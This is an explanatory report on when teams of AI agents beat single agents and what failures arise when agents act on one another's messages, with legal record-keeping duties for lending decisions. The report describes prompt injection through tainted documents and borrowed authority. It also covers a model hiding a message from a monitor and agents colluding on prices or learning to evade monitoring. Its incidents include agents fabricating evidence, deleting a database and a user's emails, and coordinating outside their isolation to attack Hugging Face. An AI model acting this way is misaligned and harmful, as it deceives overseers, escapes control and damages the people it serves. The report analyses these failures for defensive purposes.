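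Comparing a team's gain with the single agent's score creates a subtler statistical problem. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so a lucky run by the single agent raises its score and lowers the gain. Yang and Shi show that even if ability had no effect on the gain, a line fitted to the gain against the single agent's score would have a slope of −(1 − *λ*), where *λ* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. If luck accounted for a fifth of the variation, the slope would be −0.2. The gain is therefore expected to look somewhat smaller for higher-scoring agents even when teams help all agents equally.

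### Testing the rule on customer service

Yang and Shi used τ²-bench to test the rule in about 7,950 simulated conversations between agents and customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran the conversations with six models and compared a single agent that handled everything with a team of three. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a third agent advised on company policy. All three ran on the same model and shared a token budget several times what the single agent typically used.

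The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, and about equally well in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points over the 12 combinations in the main analysis. The rule predicted a gain in two of the 13, where a single agent solved about a third of the tasks, but the team lost 13 points in one and 22 in the other. In the combination where the team did about equally well, a single agent solved close to 45% of the tasks, and the team gained 10 points when the researchers used a different model to play the customer.

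The worst result came from Gemini 3 Flash on the telecoms tasks, where the success rate fell from 91.3% with one agent to 10.7% with the team. The team ran out of budget in 68% of these conversations, and even when it finished, it succeeded only a third of the time. When the researchers removed the budget limit in three low-scoring combinations, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

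This team was seriously flawed because its orchestrator gave the database agent orders without seeing the definitions of that agent's tools. Only 25% of the orchestrator's orders to change a record went through exactly as written, and 13% named a tool that did not exist. A fix raised the 25% to 72% in a small trial, but the researchers didn't repeat the full experiment with it. The results are therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against orchestrated teams in general. A company's developers could easily make the same mistake while trying to limit an orchestrator's permissions.

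Yang and Shi could not determine whether the team's disadvantage grows as the single agent improves. They measured each model's ability on the other two companies' tasks to avoid the statistical problem with gains. The estimated slope was −0.41, but its interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68, which is compatible with a steep decline or no decline.

The most important finding for a lender may be that the policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. A narrower checker may work better. Yang and Shi cite Kang and colleagues, whose agents checked actions against the conversation and raised pass^4 by 6 to 12 points on the airline tasks.

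### Teams with the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same maximum number of "thinking tokens", the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The questions required several linked facts. For example, a question might require identifying a book's author, then the author's birthplace, and then the river that runs through it.

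One agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest. That budget was 100 tokens, too few for any design to reason usefully. The average success rates for the single agent and two of the teams were:

| Thinking tokens | One agent | Chain of agents | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

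The single agent barely improved between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, while the debating agents nearly caught up. A company that allows a large token budget may therefore find little difference in accuracy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate had a raw score of 47.0% at 5,000 tokens, compared with 41.9% for the standard single agent. The gap narrowed to 1.5 points when the researchers prompted the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering. They caution that Google's software gives only an approximate count of Gemini's thinking tokens.

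Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has in its context and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. A result from information theory called the data processing inequality states that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary of a file cannot contain more information about the answer than the file itself. An orchestrator that reads only a worker's summary of a bank statement might miss a payment that the worker considered unimportant.

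The inequality is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly and that the team starts with the same information. If three agents search three databases, they can bring back facts that one agent with the same number of turns would never have seen. Tran and Kiela tested only text-only agents without tools, so their results don't cover this case, which is where the financial teams gained most.

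To test the effect of imperfect context, the researchers damaged the text and compared one agent with a chain of agents. The single agent did better when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the chain did better at 70%. The single agent also stayed ahead when the researchers added irrelevant sentences about similar topics. These results give some support for using teams of agents on badly corrupted text, but a few irrelevant pages in a long loan file would not by themselves be a reason to add agents.

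The two designs also made different mistakes. On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both were right on 265, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the chain was right on 72. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This helped it find answers that the single agent missed, but it also drifted away from the question more often. Choosing the right answer whenever either design had found it would give a score of 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. Most of the potential value of adding the chain therefore depends on having a reliable way to choose between the two answers.

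### Anthropic's research team and Cognition's objection

Anthropic's research system, which the company described in June 2025, is probably the best-known commercial example of a successful team. A lead agent divides a question among several subagents, which search for information at the same time. In Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored about 90% higher than Opus 4 alone.

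The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. The team therefore used almost four times as many tokens as the single agent. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's own account to support the view that much of the advantage comes from this additional computation. Several agents, each with its own context, can still read more material than fits into one context, and a company may find a better answer worth the money. But the test was internal and did not compare the team and the single agent at equal token use.

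In the same month, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against such teams in an essay titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". It pointed out that an agent's actions involve decisions that other agents may not see. For example, if one agent draws the background of a game and another draws its characters, each may choose a different visual style. Giving both agents the original instructions does not help if those instructions never mentioned style. Cognition recommended keeping the work in one continuous context.

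The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest because the companies had different tasks in mind. Agents that only search and read cannot interfere with one another's work, and the lead agent can resolve contradictions at the end. But agents writing parts of the same program have to make compatible choices as they work.

A more recent study, Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), reports that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability" when two of them share the work. This loss is much larger than the 2–15% that Kim and colleagues found on software tasks, perhaps because the agents divided the work differently. Neither study found an average benefit from adding agents.

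Teams of coding agents can do better than single agents when a computer can check each part of the work. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct, including a team version that splits each problem into smaller goals. For a single agent working step by step, one long attempt was the best use of up to about 22 model calls. Beyond that, it was better to divide the same number of calls between two separate attempts. For the team, one long attempt remained better up to about 1,200 calls, so the team could put far more computation to use on a single problem. Few business decisions have an equivalent of a proof checker, and lending decisions do not.

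### Models that learn to work together

Most of these experiments used models that developers had not trained specifically for teamwork. Better models might remove the problem, but general ability doesn't seem to be enough. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in an environment where agents lost nothing by helping each other and were all instructed to help. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50%. Giving weaker models an explicit procedure for cooperation roughly doubled their results. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that an agent can be good at its own task and still fail to pass on what another agent needs.

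Developers can also train agents directly to cooperate. *Avalon-M1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model according to rewards, and bases the reward on what the group achieves. After training, the agents sent most of their private messages through central agents, while many also followed the public discussion. This pattern, which nobody had prescribed, suggests that a coordinator can be useful even to agents that are free to organise themselves. However, a company does not control such a coordinator the way the lender controls its orchestrator.

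Trained teams also became less efficient as they grew. *Avalon-M1* describes output with a power law, *Y* ∝ *N*^*β*, where *N* is the number of agents. For code, *β* was below 1, so doubling the number of agents produced less than twice as much code. If *β* were 0.8, for example, doubling the team would raise output by 74%. For public messages, *β* was above 1, so communication grew faster than the team. A larger team may still be worthwhile on a large project if it finishes sooner, but these figures don't show that a trained team makes better decisions than one agent.

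### Which tasks suit one agent, an orchestrated team or peers?

One agent is the best starting point when each step depends on earlier ones, when the relevant material fits into its context, or when it has to hold a conversation with a customer. The evidence is strongest for sequential planning and for linked questions where one agent and a team get equal thinking budgets. It is weaker for customer service, because the main experiment tested a flawed team. A high single-agent score is another reason to be cautious about adding agents, but 45% is too uncertain to use as a cut-off.

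An orchestrated team is most promising when agents can work on parts of a task separately and an orchestrator can combine their results without much loss. Financial research fits this description, and so does the fraud investigation in the loan example if it covers several databases. A team is even more promising when the material is too large for one context or the orchestrator has an independent way to check the results. If a company combines cheap and expensive models, the expensive one is not necessarily the better orchestrator. In three pairs of models that Kim and colleagues tested in both arrangements, a weaker orchestrator with stronger workers did slightly better than the reverse. Most of these mixed teams still scored well below a team made up entirely of the stronger model.

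Peers are worth testing when agents need to explore many leads and one agent's discovery can change what the others should look for. Web search is the clearest example, but the advantage over an orchestrator is small and depends on the model. In the tests with newer models, Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 50% of the web searches with peers, 44% with an orchestrator and 36% alone. Gemini 3.0 Flash did better with an orchestrator (48%) than with peers (40%), while GPT-5.2 reached 48% with either. All three models did better in at least one kind of team than alone, so teams can still help stronger models.

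A lender can test this on old applications whose correct figures it knows. It would run one agent first, then run the same agent with as many tokens as the proposed team would use, and then run the team. It should choose the team's design before seeing any results. It should also score each step separately, because a team may read the nine documents better than one agent and still make worse recommendations.

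## What can go wrong when agents act on each other's messages?

Some harms appear only when agents respond to one another, especially if they belong to different owners. A test on old loan applications measures a team's accuracy but can miss these harms. In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a biology textbook to $24 million because each kept changing its price in response to the other (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*).

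Two simple pricing rules can produce a runaway price. For example, one program might always charge 25% more than its rival, while the other always charges 1% less. Each round multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or 1.2375, so a $100 book passes $24 million in 59 rounds. Neither program has a bug, and either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

A single faulty agent causes a different kind of harm. Reid and colleagues cite two accounts that users posted on X. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live production database. In the other, Meta's director of alignment watched an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, delete all her emails. Neither loss required a message from another agent, and a limit on what the agent could delete would have contained it. Testing the agent alone might also have revealed the fault, whereas testing either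 of the Amazon programs alone would have revealed nothing.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures between agents by whether the agents have the same goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as plain text, leaving out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. Everything in the chatbot's message was true, and the booking agent's assumptions are usually correct.

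Hammond and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3.5 on different countries' rules for letting emergency vehicles pass. One moved to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows that two agents can each follow a correct rule and still block the road. But the failure rate is weak evidence about real systems, because the model is old and the researchers built in the contradiction.

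Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one side without being worse for any other. For example, a diner's assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and later cancel all but one. Restaurants might respond by demanding deposits, which would leave honest diners worse off too. Lenders would have a similar problem if borrowers' agents each filed forty full applications and accepted one offer, because every lender would pay for a credit report.

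Making each agent more faithful to its user does not prevent conflict, since the assistant that books every table is serving its user. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and Reid and colleagues note that the models were given neutral instructions. Enforceable quotas have long protected resources that people share, and they could also limit agents.

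Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, usually because it raises the prices customers pay. The best-documented business example comes from German petrol stations, which widely adopted price-setting software from 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, margins over the wholesale price rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Reid and colleagues, who cite work by the same lead researcher, put the rise at roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors.

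The petrol programs were not language models, and the evidence for collusion comes from margins, not from any record of an agreement. This kind of collusion is hard to police because each program can learn from its rivals' prices that undercutting them is unprofitable, without exchanging any messages. Agents that do exchange text could hide what they are arranging. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got a concealed message past a monitoring model 26% of the time. The researchers had told it to try, so the result shows that it can hide messages but not that it would do so unprompted.

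Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent can pursue its own side's interests more effectively.

### Why messages are a security problem

A language model receives the developer's instructions, an applicant's payslip and a note from another agent as one sequence of text, and it has learned to follow instructions that appear in text. Developers can label the parts that are only documents, and training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in those parts, but neither guarantees that it won't. Ordinary software can keep instructions separate from data. For example, a database can store whatever a customer types in the "name" field as a name, even if the words are a command.

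Anyone who writes a document therefore has some influence over the agent that reads it. In the lender's peer system, the document agent might run on a small, cheap model because reading payslips is easy. If a tainted payslip distorts its report, the credit agent may accept that report. The credit agent runs on a much stronger model, which might have detected something odd in the payslip, but it receives only the report. Reid and colleagues add that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt, so agents tend to treat a message from another agent as approved.

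The influence can spread if the receiving agent repeats the tainted text in its own messages. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that counted 506 attempts to influence agents in this way within 72 hours. At least 60 came from one account. The count does not show how many attempts succeeded, but a company whose agents read public websites should expect them to encounter such text.

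The lender's directed system reduces this risk by restricting what agents can pass on. Its payslip agent returns only a monthly income, and software rejects any other kind of answer. A six-digit number carries about 20 bits of information, which is too little for an instruction. The income figure can still be false, so the lender still needs to compare it with the bank statement.

Some messages need free text, such as a fraud agent's explanation of why a file looks suspicious. Reid and colleagues list several ways to handle these. An agent without tools can rewrite the untrusted text for the others, which disrupts many but not all hidden instructions. Software can also label each piece of data with its origin and carry the label through every step. The lender's code could then refuse to pay into an account whose number came only from an applicant's upload. The agents can also work with placeholders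 instead of real account numbers, and trusted code can insert the real values after checking that the recipient is allowed to receive them.

Placeholders also help with leaks. In research that Reid and colleagues cite, models disclosed private information in roughly 40% of summaries of multi-party meetings, even after explicit instructions about privacy. An agent that handled two loan applicants in one conversation might mention one applicant's debts in a letter to the other. The lender can largely prevent this by starting a separate context for each applicant's file.

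### Borrowed authority and shared logins

An agent can get around limits set by its developers by messaging another agent that has more permissions. The intake agent in the peer system cannot pay out a loan, but it can write to the payments agent, which can. If the payments agent mistakes the message for an approved instruction, it logs in with its own account and sends the money. The login is valid and the amount is permitted, so the payment passes every check at the bank even though nobody with authority approved the loan. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, and it also affects software without language models.

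Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on less authority than it has. An agent that asks for help with one loan file should pass on permission for that file only. They also recommend checking for a current approval at every privileged action instead of once at the start of a task. In their example, a company lets a procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of several days of negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company cannot cancel the deal on its own and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

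Shared logins make such failures harder to trace. If five of a lender's agents use the same account, the log shows that the account approved a loan, but not which agent used it or on whose behalf. The lender also cannot block the faulty agent without blocking the other four. Each running copy of an agent should therefore have its own identity, linked to a named person responsible for it. These identity records also help with shutting agents down, because an agent that stops may leave others it started still running.

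When dealing with another company, the lender may not know who controls the agent on the other side, or even whether it is an agent. An agent with a bad record can return under a new name unless the companies share a system of lasting identities. Each company can also sign its records cryptographically. This makes later changes detectable but, as with signed payment mandates, does not prove that the contents are true.

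Limited permissions reduce the damage when these protections fail. If the payments agent can release at most $15,000 per file and $60,000 a day without a person's approval, deceiving it can cost the lender no more than $60,000 a day, however persuasive the messages are. The lender can also separate duties so that no agent can both propose and approve a payment. Two agents on the same model may both accept the same tainted message, so code or a person should handle at least one of these duties.

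### The Australian framework for agents that cross company boundaries

Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework sorts failures between agents into broad classes. The examples below apply them to lending.

| Class of failure | Example in lending | Possible controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Two companies' agents mean different things by "income" | Fixed message formats; agreed definitions | Each company internally; all of them together for shared terms |
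| Propagation and contagion | A tainted document influences one agent after another | Few permissions; filters; labels of origin | Each company; the operator of a shared platform for labels that cross companies |
| Strategic and incentive failures | Lenders' agents settle on high interest rates | Monitoring of prices across the whole market | The platform's operator, using data that the lenders agreed to share |
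| Infrastructure and environment failures | Thousands of borrowers' agents switch to the same lender at once | Delays before deals take effect; automatic pauses | The platform's operator |

The framework adds the last two classes for platforms shared by several companies. Its precedent for the fourth class is the 2010 "flash crash", which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off US stock markets. Trading algorithms probably contributed to the crash. Hammond and colleagues' categories of conflict and collusion both fall under strategic failures.

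The framework also covers failures in how companies govern their agents, such as being unable to find out who caused an error, or testing each agent but never the whole system. It groups controls by whether they prevent failures, limit the consequences or test the other controls. Identity systems and logs form a fourth group because the other controls depend on them.

Its most useful idea for a company is to ask who can apply each control. The lender can start giving its own agents structured messages right away, but it cannot inspect another lender's agent or monitor a whole market. On the open internet, there may be no operator who can do so either. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, and to keep their own agents' tasks and tools narrow unless they can verify the other agent.

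Companies can also profit when their agents collude, which gives them little reason to investigate. For example, a lender makes more money if its agent has learned to keep interest rates high. Reid and colleagues conclude that a shared agreement has to require monitoring from all participants. They also warn against training agents to avoid setting off the monitor, because the agents could learn to coordinate in ways that it does not detect.

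The evidence behind the framework is uneven. The framework draws on published research and consultations with people from insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, including ten named in the acknowledgements. Many of the findings on bargaining and shared resources come from simulations, while the evidence on petrol prices and the flash crash comes from older kinds of software. Reid and colleagues present their controls as options that could work in principle, but do not measure how many failures each would prevent. For now, the framework is more useful as a checklist than for estimating risk.

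### Incidents with teams of agents

One of the framework's clearest real examples comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person stopped it.

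The case is relevant to companies because organising an event is ordinary office work, although AI Village is not a company and its agents ran on models that are now old. o3's invention would have had little effect if no other agent had acted on it. The mistake spread even though the agents ran on models from different developers. A record of who had created the file, and from what source, would have made the error much easier to find. In a directed system, a lookup that returned "not found" could have stopped the run.

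A much larger incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype not intended for release, and Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* notes that the test ran with reduced safeguards. The incident shows that isolation between agents can fail on a large scale, but because of these conditions it does not show how likely this is in a company's system.

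Public reports are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in business. Reid and colleagues note that incident databases mostly record dramatic failures that have already become public, while companies have reputational reasons not to disclose the rest. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants these companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. METR's count is not limited to teams of agents, so it doesn't show whether teams are more dangerous than single agents.

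### Can an orchestrator be misled too?

An orchestrator that is a language model can misread a message or follow a tainted one, just as its workers can. It may also be easier to reach. If workers communicate only through the orchestrator, text from any worker reaches it in one message and the other workers in two. If the orchestrator holds the login for payments, misleading it is enough to release the money.

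Some evidence suggests that planning mistakes matter most. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. The study examined mistakes, not deception, but a plan that someone had deliberately influenced would pass through the same steps.

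Peer systems do not avoid this concentration entirely. In the lender's peer system, only the payments agent can send money, so a thief needs to influence only that agent. Letting all five agents send money would give the thief five possible targets instead of one. At least one agent must be able to pay, so the risk in practice depends on how much text from outside can reach the agents with that power.

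An orchestrator written in ordinary code does better here because the wording of a message can't make it skip a step, though it can still act on a false figure. It also gives more power to the people who maintain it. Anyone who can edit the table of permitted next steps can remove the underwriter's approval step for every applicant at once, so the lender should require a second employee to review changes to that table.

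The effect of direction varies from one risk to another:

| Risk | What direction does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents do the same task, or neither does | Removes it, if code assigns every task | The agents no longer have to agree on who does what |
| An agent misunderstands a handoff | Reduces it | Required fields expose missing information but not wrong information |
| Tainted text spreads between agents | Reduces it if agents return only fixed fields; otherwise moves it to the orchestrator | A model that reads every worker's report also reads any tainted one |
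| An agent borrows another's authority | Reduces it if the payments system checks for approval; otherwise moves it to the orchestrator | Workers lose the power to act, but the orchestrator may keep it |
| An unauthorised change affects every case | Increases it | All cases pass through one set of rules |
| Conflict or collusion with other companies' agents | Leaves it mostly unchanged | Each company directs only its own side |

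The problem in the last row limits what any lender can achieve by redesigning its own system. Five competing lenders could each use a fixed workflow in which one agent suggests an interest rate after looking at the other lenders' published rates. Even if every workflow followed its rules and an underwriter approved every loan, the agents might still learn that lower rates bring no lasting advantage. Borrowers would then pay more.

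## What must a company be able to show for a high-stakes decision?

A refused applicant, a regulator or a court may ask a lender to explain a decision months later. By then the agents' working context is gone, and the lender may have moved to a newer model. The lender can produce only what its system recorded at the time, and several laws now specify some of what that record must contain.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

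A company can identify high-stakes decisions by checking four things about each action an agent may take: how much harm a mistake would cause, how many people one mistake would affect, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether it affects somebody's legal rights.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Can the company undo it? | People affected by one mistake | Legal rights involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
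| Ask for a missing payslip | A short delay | Yes | One | Rarely |
| Refuse a loan | No loan, or a dearer one elsewhere | Partly; a later offer may come too late | One | Yes |
| Pay out $15,000 | Loss of the money, or a debt in a stranger's name | Rarely, once the money is spent | One or two | Yes |
| Lower the debt limit for all applicants | Varies by applicant | For future applicants only | Everyone who applies | Yes |
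| Dismiss an employee | Loss of income | Partly | One | Yes |

A bad result on one criterion can be enough, so averaging the four would be a mistake. Suppose the lender handles 2,000 applications a month and someone accidentally sets the debt limit to 20% instead of 25%. If 5% of applicants fall between the two limits, the lender wrongly refuses 100 people in a month, although each refusal does no more harm than one caused by a misread payslip.

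The EU's AI Act classifies decisions by purpose, not by the amount of money at stake. It treats systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, according to the trade federation Leaseurope. A €300 instalment plan for a shopper can therefore fall under the strict rules, while a €2 million loan to a company is outside this category. A company that used only the Act's high-risk list to identify its high-stakes decisions would miss some of the most expensive ones.

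### The file behind a refused loan

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant from the earlier example who takes home $2,400 a month. With the new loan, her debt repayments would be 31.0% of her take-home pay, and the limit is 25%. A complete file would contain five things:

- the reason, which is the ratio and the limit it exceeded;
- the data, including the pay figure, the payslip it came from and the version of the lending policy;
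- the people responsible, here the underwriter who accepted the draft and the manager in charge of the policy;
- the record of each step, with the prompts, model versions and tool results;
- a way to contest the decision, such as sending a corrected payslip to an employee who can change the outcome.

The lender can also work out what would have changed the result. Under the same limit, she could afford $190 a month for a new loan, enough to repay a loan of about $8,540 over five years. A smaller loan was one of the permitted outcomes, so the lender should be able to explain why it refused her outright.

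No single law described here requires this exact list. The duties come from different laws and apply at different times.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own system is both. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard a system's output and to stop the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, although the exemption may be harder to apply to a fraud score that also feeds into the credit assessment.

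The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the lender's duties as a deployer once the system is running. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think the system presents a risk. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system, even if the system only assists an underwriter.

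Deployers have to keep the logs for at least six months. That is short for a five-year loan, where the first missed payment may come in the second year. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so if the lender calls another company's fraud agent, it needs a contract to get that agent's records.

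A deployer that uses a system to evaluate people's credit must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. If a decision significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved the start date for credit scoring and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to its recitals, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Omnibus did not change the start date of Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, but it postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so that right may have little practical effect before December 2027.

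The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Further units of the same type and model can also go into service without new obligations as long as the design stays the same, so a lender could apparently buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and remain exempt. Agents rarely stay unchanged for that long, though. The provision does not specify whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change, but replacing an orchestrator with peer agents very likely does.

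The Omnibus also affects lenders that build on someone else's model. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models and tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. To check whether its system refuses one ethnic group more often, a lender may need data that it would normally be forbidden to use. The Omnibus allows this where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it limits access and reuse and requires the lender to delete the data afterwards.

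The Omnibus lists "agentic AI" under a code for "other emerging AI technologies". Such codes describe which kinds of system an outside assessment body is qualified to inspect. Among the listed high-risk uses, they currently cover only biometric systems, such as face recognition, so this code does not apply to a loan decision.

### When a score is already the decision

European data protection law already applies to the refusal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The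 European Commission proposed a rewording of Article 22 in November 2025, so a lender should check which text is in force.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person makes the final choice at an approval gate. In one case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the German credit bureau Schufa. Schufa argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had decided. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

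The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, but the reasoning could extend to an underwriter who accepts almost every draft from an agent, since the agent would then be making the decision in practice. To show that its underwriters make the decisions, the lender would need records of how often they changed the outcome and what they looked at. The ruling is also relevant to agents of different companies, because if the lender always follows an outside fraud agent's verdict, that agent may be making a decision of its own.

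In February 2025, the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far the result would have changed with different personal data. The lender in the example could tell the applicant that she would have passed with take-home pay of about $2,975.

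### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. Saying that she did not meet the lender's internal standards, or that her score was too low, is not specific enough. Under the rule's official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the bureau that supplied the report and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute errors.

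These duties apply whether an employee, a formula or a group of agents made the decision, so the lender cannot excuse a vague reason by saying that its system is complex.

Bank supervisors provide much less guidance on agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announces guidance that the agency issued with two other federal regulators in April to replace the 2011 version. The new guidance covers the development, testing, monitoring and governance of models, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

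This guidance defines "model" more narrowly than usual, as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules. If the lender were a large bank, the guidance would not cover its affordability formula, which is too simple, or its agents, which are too new. It would clearly cover only a conventional statistical credit score. An opinion article in American Banker complains that the regulators have left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The regulators said in April that they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Until they issue something more specific, a bank that cites model-risk guidance as its reason for preferring an orchestrator is going beyond the text.

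### California's rule on dismissals

California has gone further on decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that from 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate its output. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

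The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer who checks the personnel file may find that the employee was on protected leave, which the timecards did not show. In that case, the flag cannot support a dismissal.

The employer also has to tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name a contact for questions. On request, the employer must give the employee a meaningful description of their own data that the system used. The law lets reviewers use their own evidence or the data behind the system's output, so a careful second reading of the same timecards could be enough. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* overstates the requirement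 by reporting that reviewers must bring their own evidence.

The burden of proof may matter more to system designers than the penalty, which is $500 per violation according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a dismissal, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the review and notice requirements. A log entry that reads "approved" would be weak evidence of corroboration, so the employer would do better to record which documents the reviewer opened and what they confirmed.

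The law has large gaps. It does not define "primarily", and a union contract can waive its requirements under certain conditions. Its review and notice requirements apply only to discipline and dismissal, whereas the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Some of the law's other bans apply more broadly; for example, an employer may not use an automated system to infer an employee's protected status, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it.

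### Singapore's framework and the Air Canada ruling

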